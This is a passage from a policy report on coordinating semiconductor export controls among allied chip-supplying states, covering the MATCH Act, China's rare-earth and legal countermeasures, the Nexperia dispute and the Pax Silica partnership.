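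The United States joined in on 6 September 2024 and gave other governments an incentive to adopt equivalent controls. Under a new licence exception, exporters can send a listed technology to a country with such controls without an individual American licence, which gives companies there easier access to American goods. CSIS counted eleven eligible countries and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every technology.

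These controls don't require a vote, so Russia cannot block them. But each government can also loosen its rules without the others' agreement, and national control lists may come to differ. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that companies can freely move a good from an EU member state that controls its export to one that does not, and export it from there. The Commission proposed a legal framework that would let EU states jointly adopt any controls Russia had vetoed.

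### Three proposals for a smaller regime

In May 2022 two American export-control specialists, one a former senior Commerce Department official, called for a new regime of "techno-democracies". Allied sanctions on Russia had just shown that European and Asian governments could quickly change their export laws and use them against a named country, and the two specialists wanted to make that cooperation permanent before the urgency faded. Under their proposal, governments would first set out in a common document what they had already agreed to do about Russia, then write a charter, and then quickly adopt a first set of new controls to prove that the regime worked. These controls would most likely cover goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes.

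Each member would need laws that let it restrict exports to particular countries, users and uses, and enough staff to enforce them. In return, members would remove many barriers to trade among themselves, and most American controls on foreign-made goods would no longer apply to exports from member states. The proposal ruled out protectionism as a purpose, but acknowledged that members would find it hard to tell whether a control presented as a security measure was really trade policy.

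Later in 2022, after the American chip controls of October, CSIS proposed a coalition broader than the Wassenaar Arrangement that would include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have important chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar. Members would share information, notify one another of exports in advance, and jointly check who was really using the goods. CSIS worried that companies in Japan, South Korea and Europe would otherwise replace American technology in their products to escape American rules. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had already said that Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan and the Netherlands.

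The 2026 article in Just Security calls for a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. These are the six governments that could control both the finished inputs to AI chips and the parts of an EUV machine. They would first control exports of chipmaking equipment and eventually extend the controls to the whole supply chain. According to the article, members would get more predictable rules and equal terms for their companies, and chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese firms for ASML's machines.

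| Proposal | Members | Goods | Decision rule | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Techno-democracies" (2022) | A core group of European and Pacific allies, not listed by name | Technologies, users and uses that the older regimes cannot cover | Members decide together; no voting rule | Counter Chinese economic dominance and military use of civilian technology, secure supply chains, protect human rights |
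| CSIS (2022) | A coalition broader than Wassenaar, with Taiwan, Singapore and Israel | Advanced chips and the means to make them | Regular consultation; no voting rule | Halt China's progress in advanced semiconductors |
| CoCom 2.0 (2026) | US, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Chipmaking equipment first, then the whole supply chain | Voluntary membership; no voting rule | Limit China's capacity for economic coercion, technological dominance and military threats |

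None of the three proposals specifies what happens when members disagree. The original CoCom let each member veto certain sales, which protected the strictest member's policy. A new group would need a rule for cases where, for example, the Netherlands wants to license a machine and the United States objects. Without one, the outcome would depend on which government could put more pressure on the other.

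CSIS's later paper on Wassenaar raises further difficulties. Many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, so abandoning the arrangement could leave gaps in those laws. European governments fear that a regime openly aimed at China would provoke Beijing, and that its controls might mainly benefit American companies. The paper describes licence exceptions as more promising, and reports suggestions for small groups, modelled on the G7, that would include countries such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands.

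### The equipment deal of 2023

The best evidence on whether such a group could work is the understanding the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached in late January 2023. The three governments did not publish it, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. CSIS inferred its likely contents from officials' accounts, the American rules and Dutch law.

The deal had two main parts. The Netherlands and Japan would stop selling China advanced lithography machines, which CSIS took to mean immersion machines as well as EUV. They would also keep their companies from "backfilling", or selling China substitutes for equipment that American companies could no longer supply. Backfilling worried Washington because US export controls had made it profitable. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had seen little point in spending billions to compete with dominant American firms, but a Chinese market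 without those firms might have justified the expense. They could then have used the new products to compete with the American firms in other markets.

American officials also had to help the Dutch find a legal basis for export controls. EU law lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods that may contribute to nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them. CSIS thinks this is one reason the American rules focused so heavily on Chinese supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions. The Dutch cabinet could have used that argument to act without a vote in parliament or the consent of other EU states.

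The Netherlands introduced controls on ASML's more advanced immersion machines in 2023, but did not extend them to older models until September 2024, about 19 months after the deal. American licence requirements for some of the older machines only partly filled this gap. Just Security reports that Chinese companies rushed to stockpile the older machines and have since used them to make advanced chips by patterning the same layer repeatedly.

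The delay has lasting effects because lithography machines work for decades. Publicity made the rush worse, because once the press had reported the three governments' deal, Chinese buyers knew what to order and that they should hurry. A future group could avoid some of this by imposing temporary licence requirements on the day it announces a new control.

CSIS nevertheless judged in 2023 that the deal had gained years. It warned that Germany and South Korea also had to join, since both make equipment or components that could weaken the controls.

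### The STRIDE Act

Congress is considering two ways to bring the allies closer to American policy. In late April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act. According to Just Security, the act would require the secretary of state to identify a "shared set of objectives" with allies and to coordinate export controls across the chip supply chain. The coordination would cover design software, skilled workers, and materials such as photoresists and specialty gases, which Just Security describes as a significant gap in American controls.

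The STRIDE Act would require American officials to negotiate with other governments, which could still refuse to agree. Just Security therefore suggests pairing the act with trade benefits, as in the US agreement that commits Taiwan to change its export-control rules in return for better access to the US market.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline. The procedure is similar in the House and Senate versions:

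1. American officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories they want to control.
2. Diplomats ask every allied country that produces such equipment to adopt controls with the same practical effect.
3. By the deadline, officials tell Congress which allies have done so.
4. For any ally that has not, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that country's equipment, including its servicing.
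5. Officials can lift these controls once the ally has adopted its own, and must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that it has materially weakened them.

Reports about the deadline differ because versions of the bill differ. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) originally gave officials 150 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) extended the deadline to 240 days. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets it at 150 days but allows a longer extension.

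| Provision | Senate bill of 13 April 2026 | House substitute of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Servicing at targeted factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | None stated | After five years |

Even 300 days would be about half as long as the Dutch delay after the 2023 deal. But Chinese companies would again know what to buy before the controls took effect. Under both versions, officials who want an extension must tell Congress what they have done to prevent such stockpiling.

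The bills define a chokepoint as equipment that no "country of concern", such as China, produces in sufficient quantity and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate text, production is sufficient if it could meet 75 percent of demand from all countries of concern. Capabilities are comparable if chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese tool, considering its cost, speed, reliability and precision. The Senate bill also lists certain equipment from the start, including all immersion lithography machines and the tools for making the vertical connections that high-bandwidth memory needs.

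Both texts would lower the threshold for American content from 25 percent to zero, so a single American part could bring a foreign machine under US rules. The 25 percent threshold had reportedly kept ASML's EUV machine outside those rules. Both texts also cover foreign equipment that contains chips designed or made with American technology, as almost all modern machines do. Because the definitions include components, Germany would probably count as an allied supplier for its mirrors and lasers.

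The bills would exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, including those of Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. The exemption would remove one reason for South Korea to oppose the bills, but the companies would still need the annual American licences they rely on now.

### Objections from the Netherlands, the EU and industry

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that it goes "way too far". He objected to American rules for Dutch exports and warned that chip industries elsewhere in Europe would suffer too. He said that if the bill passed, the Dutch government would tell Washington "to not enforce it".

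The American administration may have some sympathy for that request. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the government had not substantively updated its equipment controls since December 2024 and had considered relaxing some chip controls. The bill would compel American officials as well as allied ones, because it says the Commerce Department "shall" act if an ally does not.

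The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, made a narrower objection in early December. He said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation instead of imposing them unilaterally, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). His position does not rule out tighter controls if Europe has a say in them.

ASML would lose the most. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of its net revenue, according to IO+, and the bill would threaten its sales of new immersion machines and its servicing of old ones. ASML could also face conflicting laws, because China adopted regulations in April that allow it to forbid compliance with foreign rules it considers improper. The Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose Chinese sales.

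### The sponsors' replies

The bill's supporters say it would end an unfair advantage for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. In its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), the Vandenberg Coalition argues that American toolmakers face restrictions in China that these competitors do not. As a result, it says, China has bought hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands and still receives the constant servicing they need. The bill's Senate sponsors also say it would make competition fairer, and they want to deny adversaries tools they "cannot build themselves" (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

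The complaint about unequal rules is partly right. The Netherlands now requires licences to export immersion lithography machines, but American rules are stricter on servicing and on sales to particular Chinese factories. Even equal rules would have unequal costs, because no American company makes immersion machines, so a ban on them would reduce sales for ASML and Nikon.

On sovereignty, the sponsors can point to the Senate text, which calls a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path" and asks officials to consider positive incentives. Officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy before American rules could apply to an ally's equipment. Just Security argues that an ally would assert its sovereignty by adopting the controls voluntarily, because American jurisdiction would then become unnecessary. This is unconvincing when a foreign government would apply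 the controls anyway if the ally declined. An ally would handle the paperwork and could issue its own licences, but American officials would judge whether it refused enough applications.

### Status in the defence bill

The MATCH Act's best chance of passing soon is as part of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always enacts. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to that bill. Chow (2026) described the move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

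On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed chip restrictions for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A few days later, Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass the export-control provisions without delay, including those of Pete Ricketts, the MATCH Act's lead Senate sponsor (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

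But on 8 December IO+ reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against it. Negotiators had not settled the final text, although in Stan's account of the talks in November the deadline was 150 days, as in the Senate version. If the measure is left out of the defence bill, its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, because a new Congress begins in January.

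### Does compulsion count as agreement?

If the goal is to deny China chip-making equipment, compelling supplier states to restrict exports can achieve much of what voluntary agreement would. A Dutch refusal to sell a lithography machine to a Chinese factory blocks the sale even if the Dutch government refuses reluctantly. The original CoCom was also backed by a threat. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed exports of controlled goods to the Soviet bloc.

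CoCom's members helped to write its lists and could block changes to them. Under the MATCH Act, American officials would write the list and judge whether each ally had done enough. They have a similar role under the 2024 licence exception, but an ally that declines to join that scheme loses only a benefit, whereas under the MATCH Act it would lose control over its own exports.

The threat could also weaken with use. American jurisdiction depends on American parts, software and tools, so a threshold of zero would give foreign companies a strong reason to remove them. ASML would struggle to do this soon because it makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. Makers of simpler equipment might do it within a few years, and the United States would then have less power over them than it has now.

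The allies would have to do more under a safety condition than they do under denial. They would have to supply buyers who met the standard, which American export law can't force them to do. They would also have to share intelligence, track chips and help inspectors, and a government acting under threat could do all of this slowly and badly. The allies also couldn't use the same kind of pressure to hold the United States to the rules. A group held together by American pressure would probably follow American policy, and in 2025 and 2026 the United States reopened sales of design software after 40 days and permitted sales of the H200.

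The 2023 deal is better evidence for the premise that suppliers can agree. The Netherlands and Japan gave up sales for a common policy, and each wrote its own rules. But the three governments agreed only on a limited range of equipment, and the Dutch took 19 months to close the main gap. The deal also targeted a rival that Washington had chosen. No group of chip suppliers has agreed on a rule that could require the United States to restrain its own companies.

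## China's countermeasures against chip suppliers

The states that might form a suppliers group buy some goods from China that are hard to find elsewhere. Since 2023 the Chinese government has introduced export controls on these goods, and in April 2026 it adopted rules for punishing foreign companies that obey other countries' export laws. A group that refused to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to China would have to expect both responses.

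### What the suppliers buy from China

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used to make very strong, compact magnets. Lithography machines use these magnets in the motors that position the wafer, and cars, wind turbines and missiles need them too. China produces more than 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025). Many countries have the ore, but few have plants that can separate such chemically similar metals. Dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong when hot, are the most difficult to replace.

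China also makes about 98 percent of newly produced gallium, a by-product of aluminium refining, and about 60 percent of refined germanium, which comes mainly from zinc smelting and coal ash. Gallium goes into power and radio chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses.

The fourth dependence is on older-generation chips, the cheap parts that switch power and run simple functions in cars and appliances. China has roughly a third of the world's capacity to make them, and Just Security expects it to overtake Taiwan as the largest producer by 2027.

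### Gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from August. The Netherlands had published its licence requirement for immersion lithography machines three days earlier. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, but shipments partly recovered as officials began to grant licences.

In its next round of controls, on 2 December 2024, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and made 140 additions to its Entity List of restricted companies, according to Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs*. China responded the next day by banning, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. It also forbade companies in other countries from passing these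 Chinese goods on to American buyers. Even so, Reuters later found that large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico. China appears to have trouble stopping resale through middlemen, as American officials do with AI chips.

### The rare-earth rules of 2025

In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year before, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

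The second wave came that autumn, after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September. The rule extended BIS's restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. China responded on 9 October with controls on five more rare earths and on the equipment and technology for processing them. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation*, the new licensing system covered, for the first time, foreign-made goods that contained controlled Chinese material or were made with controlled Chinese technology.

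This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule, with a very low threshold. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2025), it covered products with components containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths. Heat-resistant magnets often contain several percent of dysprosium or terbium, so on that reading a single magnet could bring a whole machine under Chinese law. Chinese officials would also have reviewed, case by case, any rare earths meant for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers, or the equipment for either. This would have let them approve exports to one chipmaker and refuse them to its competitor.

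The part of China's October rules on foreign-made goods never took effect. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The White House said China would also end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain (Lowenkron (2025), in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China separately paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, but kept the April licensing requirement for seven rare earths and the ban on sales to American military users.

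### What happened when the suspension ran out

Both governments extended the truce before it expired. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). On 9 November 2026, a day before the deadline, China extended its pause on new rare earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027.

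Buyers therefore avoided a sudden shortage, but had only about two months of certainty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal", but he had not promised to finish one by January (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)).

China kept using narrower controls during the truce. From January 2026 it tightened controls on dual-use exports to certain Japanese companies and to military users in Japan. In June it put ten American entities on its export control list, including the rare-earth miners MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and barred anyone in any country from giving them Chinese dual-use goods (Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement* (2026)). Both miners are trying to build supply that would reduce reliance on Chinese rare earths.

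### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the American Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule brought Nexperia under the same restrictions. On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which let him block or reverse company decisions. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) cites serious governance failings that threatened to remove important technology from Europe. In October a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive and placed the company's shares under a temporary administrator.

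The Chinese government then banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which cuts up finished wafers and packages the chips. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from this factory. Carmakers ran low on chips within weeks, and Honda had to close a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025).

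After China began to allow chip exports again, the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. His government called this a "constructive step" (Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks pressure from the car industry may have played a part. In February 2026, however, the court ordered an investigation of Nexperia and kept its own measures in force (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). China's export ban helped to change the minister's policy within weeks but did not return control to Wingtech. A suppliers group might resist such pressure better if its rules were legally binding and left ministers less discretion.

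The company has since split in two. The European side stopped sending wafers to China and lost the use of the Chinese packaging plants. The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached mass production with domestic ones in under 11 months, its chief executive said at a product launch (China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026)). Its managers expect three main product lines to have all-Chinese supply chains by the end of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. These are the company's claims, and older chips are far easier to replace than AI chips. The recovery was also expensive. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier.

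### The regulations of April 2026

The export bans punish countries. In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted regulations aimed at companies that carry out foreign laws. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* sets out how they work:

1. The Ministry of Justice and other agencies decide whether a foreign measure is "improper". They consider international law, the foreign state's connection to the conduct, harm to China, and any other factors they find relevant.
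2. Once they have announced a finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so.
3. Officials may order a particular company not to comply. They can also put foreign companies on a Malicious Entity List, then freeze their assets in China, restrict their trade and investment, and bar their staff.
4. Chinese companies that lose money because someone obeyed the foreign measure can sue for damages in Chinese courts.

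Squire Patton Boggs adds that a foreign company could face such a lawsuit even if it had no operations in China.

If Congress passed the MATCH Act and the Netherlands declined to adopt equivalent controls, ASML would need an American licence to repair an immersion machine at one of SMIC's factories. If American officials refused the licence and ASML did not make the repair, it could be breaking Chinese law. SMIC could sue, and China could restrict ASML's trade, including its purchases of parts. If ASML made the repair anyway, it would risk American fines and prosecution, and the United States could withhold ASML's light sources. The Chinese regulations let Chinese citizens and organisations apply for permission to obey a foreign rule. ASML's Chinese subsidiary might apply, but the text does not provide for applications from its Dutch parent.

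A Chinese court has already decided a comparable case under an older law. A shipping company in Singapore had agreed to carry equipment to Panama. The equipment was made by Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer on the American Entity List, and the company sent it back, citing American export controls and sanctions. The court made the company pay the full value of the cargo plus interest, although the contract specified Singaporean law (Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026)). China's Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026, so it is likely to guide other judges.

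So far China has used the new regulations only twice, in May and August 2026, both times against European Union investigations of subsidies to Chinese companies (China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026)). It has not yet declared an American chip control improper, so ASML's conflict is still only a threat.

The Netherlands could remove much of the legal problem by writing its own export rule. Just Security argues that China would then have no basis to use the regulations against foreign firms, because ASML would be obeying Dutch law on Dutch exports. The Chinese regulations may therefore give allied governments a reason to adopt their own controls. But China could still use its mineral controls and other new decrees, so the Netherlands would face a political conflict instead.

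In the August case, China objected that European investigators had demanded that Chinese companies hand over information located in China. A safety regime's inspectors would be making a very similar demand if they asked how a Chinese data centre was using its chips. Unless China had agreed to the inspections, it could forbid anyone to help with them.

### Rare earths on the five-part test

Rare earths do well on three parts of the test used for lithography. Many companies process them, but nearly all the capacity is in China, and a single government can stop every shipment. Refusing to sell also costs China little directly, because its rare-earth exports bring in only a few billion dollars a year, less than ASML alone earned from Chinese customers in 2025.

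China's countermeasures have their weakest effect on compute. A data centre that cannot buy dysprosium keeps the chips it has, and chip factories can keep producing with their existing lithography machines. Deliveries of new machines would be delayed, but ASML's finance chief said in October 2025 that the company had enough stock to cope in the short term. China's leverage comes mostly from other industries, such as cars and weapons, whose losses could persuade a government to change its chip policy.

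Replacing Chinese refining and magnet production would take years, according to the consultancy SFA Oxford, and Japan's experience supports this. After China interrupted shipments in 2010, Japan took about a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths from around 90 percent to around 60. China can also slow its competitors. Its October 2025 rules covered processing technology, much as the United States restricts chipmaking machines to protect its lead in chips. In November 2026 three American agencies warned that new Chinese decrees could punish companies for moving away from a single Chinese supplier (Stan (2026), in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). China's commerce ministry said the warning smeared China's laws (*Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes US business advisory on China* (2026)).

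| Input | Who could withhold it | Time to replace | When a cutoff starts to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rare earths and magnets | China | Several years | Within weeks, in car factories |
| Gallium | China | Perhaps a few years | Once stocks run out |
| Wafers for Nexperia's Chinese plants | Nexperia's European side | Under a year | Within weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | A few years | Within months |
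| EUV machines | Netherlands, United States | Perhaps a decade or more | After a year or more |

The suppliers' best chokepoints would last longer than China's, but China's would hurt sooner. In a dispute of a few months, that favours China.

### Would mutual chokepoints keep a group from acting?

If China and its chip suppliers can each cut off something the other needs, both may be afraid to act first. A suppliers group would be especially cautious because China can choose which member to punish. Suppose a group of six gains 12 units from refusing to sell, shared equally, and China retaliates against one member, which loses 5. The group still gains 7 overall, but the punished member gains only 2 and so ends up 3 worse off. If the group decides by consensus, that member will block the refusal unless the others compensate it. China's controls against Japan in 2026 were selective in this way,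 and Just Security reports that fears about relations with China are one reason for Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act.

The reply is that such threats weaken with time, because buyers can stockpile and build refineries. Suppose a country uses 10 tonnes of dysprosium a month and loses the 9 it gets from China. If new plants close the gap at a steady rate over three years, the shortage averages 4.5 tonnes a month and totals 162 tonnes. A stockpile equal to 18 months of Chinese imports would cover it. If the plants deliver nothing until the end of the third year, the country needs a stockpile twice as large. Rationing would make either stockpile last longer, since chipmaking equipment uses far less dysprosium than the car industry. The threat is also narrower than China's share of refining suggests. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute told S&P Global (2026) in May that he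 did not believe there was a shortage of neodymium, the main magnet metal, outside China.

The 2025 truce supports the first argument as it applies to new controls. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule about six weeks after issuing it, having already lifted its restrictions on chip-design software during an earlier dispute over rare earths. But it kept its older controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines. In November 2026 it added controls on remote access to AI chips, and China still kept its suspensions in place. Because each side can cut off supplies the other needs, sudden escalation has become more damaging, but neither side has had to dismantle its existing controls.

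So far, less evidence supports the reply. A year of truce gave buyers time to stockpile minerals, but not enough to build a refining industry. The short extension also makes planning harder, because investors in a new refinery cannot know whether Chinese supplies will be scarce or plentiful in February. Allied governments are now financing their own mineral projects, but these will take years to produce much, and Chinese companies can use that time to replace foreign memory chips and chipmaking machines.

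China could also use its minerals to press the United States to keep a safety rule. Taiwan and South Korea would be unlikely to risk putting such pressure on Washington. China has already made Washington suspend a policy within weeks. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would include both China and the United States, each would have something to withhold if the other cheated.

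## Pax Silica and full-stack AI exports

In December 2025 the United States brought several chip-producing allies into a partnership called Pax Silica, and in 2026 it invited American companies to sell complete AI systems abroad with government backing. Officials mainly want both efforts to increase the production and sale of AI technology. A suppliers group for AI safety could include the same governments, but it would sometimes have to turn buyers away.

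### Restricting and promoting groups

Members of a restricting group agree on which buyers to refuse, or on conditions that every buyer must meet, while members of a promoting group agree to help one another produce and sell. If a foreign government asks for 50,000 AI chips, officials in a restricting group check the request against the group's shared rules, while officials in a promoting group try to win the order.

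The same group of suppliers can both promote sales and require buyers to accept conditions first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes sharing the benefits of AI on similar terms.

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* traces a "protect" track and a "promote" track in American policy since 2018. The first includes export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule, and the second includes partnerships on telecommunications, minerals and chip supply chains. Pax Silica mostly continues the "promote" track, as Chip 4 did before it.

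### The Pax Silica Declaration

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 (full text in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The signatories encourage joint work in areas from minerals refining to data centres and frontier models, and say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They also intend to act against subsidised overproduction and dumping, which are common Western complaints about China, although the declaration does not name it.

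They promise very little on export controls. They say they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own rules.

The partnership grew quickly. India signed in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026), and the EU signed on 25 June during a second summit in Washington (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The table combines the membership lists in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains*.

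| When they signed | Signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| 2026, before the June summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | 14 |
| June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |

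By August there were 25 signatories, according to the think tank ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*.

Five of the six states that could together control the inputs to AI chips and the parts of an EUV machine have now signed Pax Silica's founding text. They include the home states of the companies that make lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has not signed, probably because of its diplomatic status. The Atlantic Council describes it as a non-signatory partner.

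The later members have also changed the partnership's character. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before India and the EU joined, explained that Washington had picked states with frontier technological capabilities, and that American officials compared the group to the G7. That explanation does not fit Panama or Kazakhstan. The Atlantic Council's broader account, that each member fills some gap in the supply chain, works better. Australia, for example, has minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. A promoting group can easily keep adding members of this kind, while a restricting group has more reason to stay small because every new member has to enforce the rules and may get a vote on them.

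### What "non-binding" means here

*Binding Without Debating* (2026), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, reports that papers prepared for the EU governments' ambassadors classed the declaration as a "nonbinding instrument". Several member states raised concerns, but the ambassadors authorised the Commission to sign in early June. The European Parliament did not debate the declaration, though EU law would have required its consent to a binding agreement on the same subjects.

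Verfassungsblog argues that the commitment may still bind the EU in practice. If European governments pay into a joint fund and train workers to American standards, leaving becomes expensive, and states outside the group may worry that suppliers will treat them as less reliable partners. The argument is plausible for a mature organisation, but in 2026 Pax Silica had spent too little for leaving to cost much.

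Pax Silica's signatories have not agreed on anything specific enough for a licensing office to apply. This is a greater obstacle to its working as a suppliers group than its non-binding status, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group also works without a treaty.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Some of them, including Italy, had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Reports that Pax Silica has 35 members, such as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, are wrong because they count the signatories of the joint statement.

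The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" that helps companies "test, deploy, and scale" AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". They want to advance both open and closed models. According to The National, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, argued at the summit that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", but through "the lens of opportunity".

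MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to growth over strict AI regulation. The Italian site Decode39 similarly describes the United States as moving from debates about AI governance to a coalition for innovation. Under either reading, signatories could still pass safety laws. The EU, for example, joined Pax Silica while developing its own comprehensive AI rules (Brussels Report, 2026).

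But the statement would make a safety condition harder to propose. A government that wanted to refuse chips to a state with weak AI rules would have to ask its partners to penalise something close to the light regulation they had just praised. Support for open models also conflicts with O'Keefe's suggestion that members control the weights of high-risk models, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

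### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a more detailed text at a retreat in San Francisco. They were the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) carries an agency account of the State Department's release, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.

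The signatories agreed on the need to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate shipments. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavour" and want stronger enforcement of national policies against undue access.

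They also proposed five working groups:

1. Policies that favour innovation.
2. The use of AI in important industries.
3. Cooperation along the AI supply chain.
4. "Safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security.
5. The security and resilience of AI technology.

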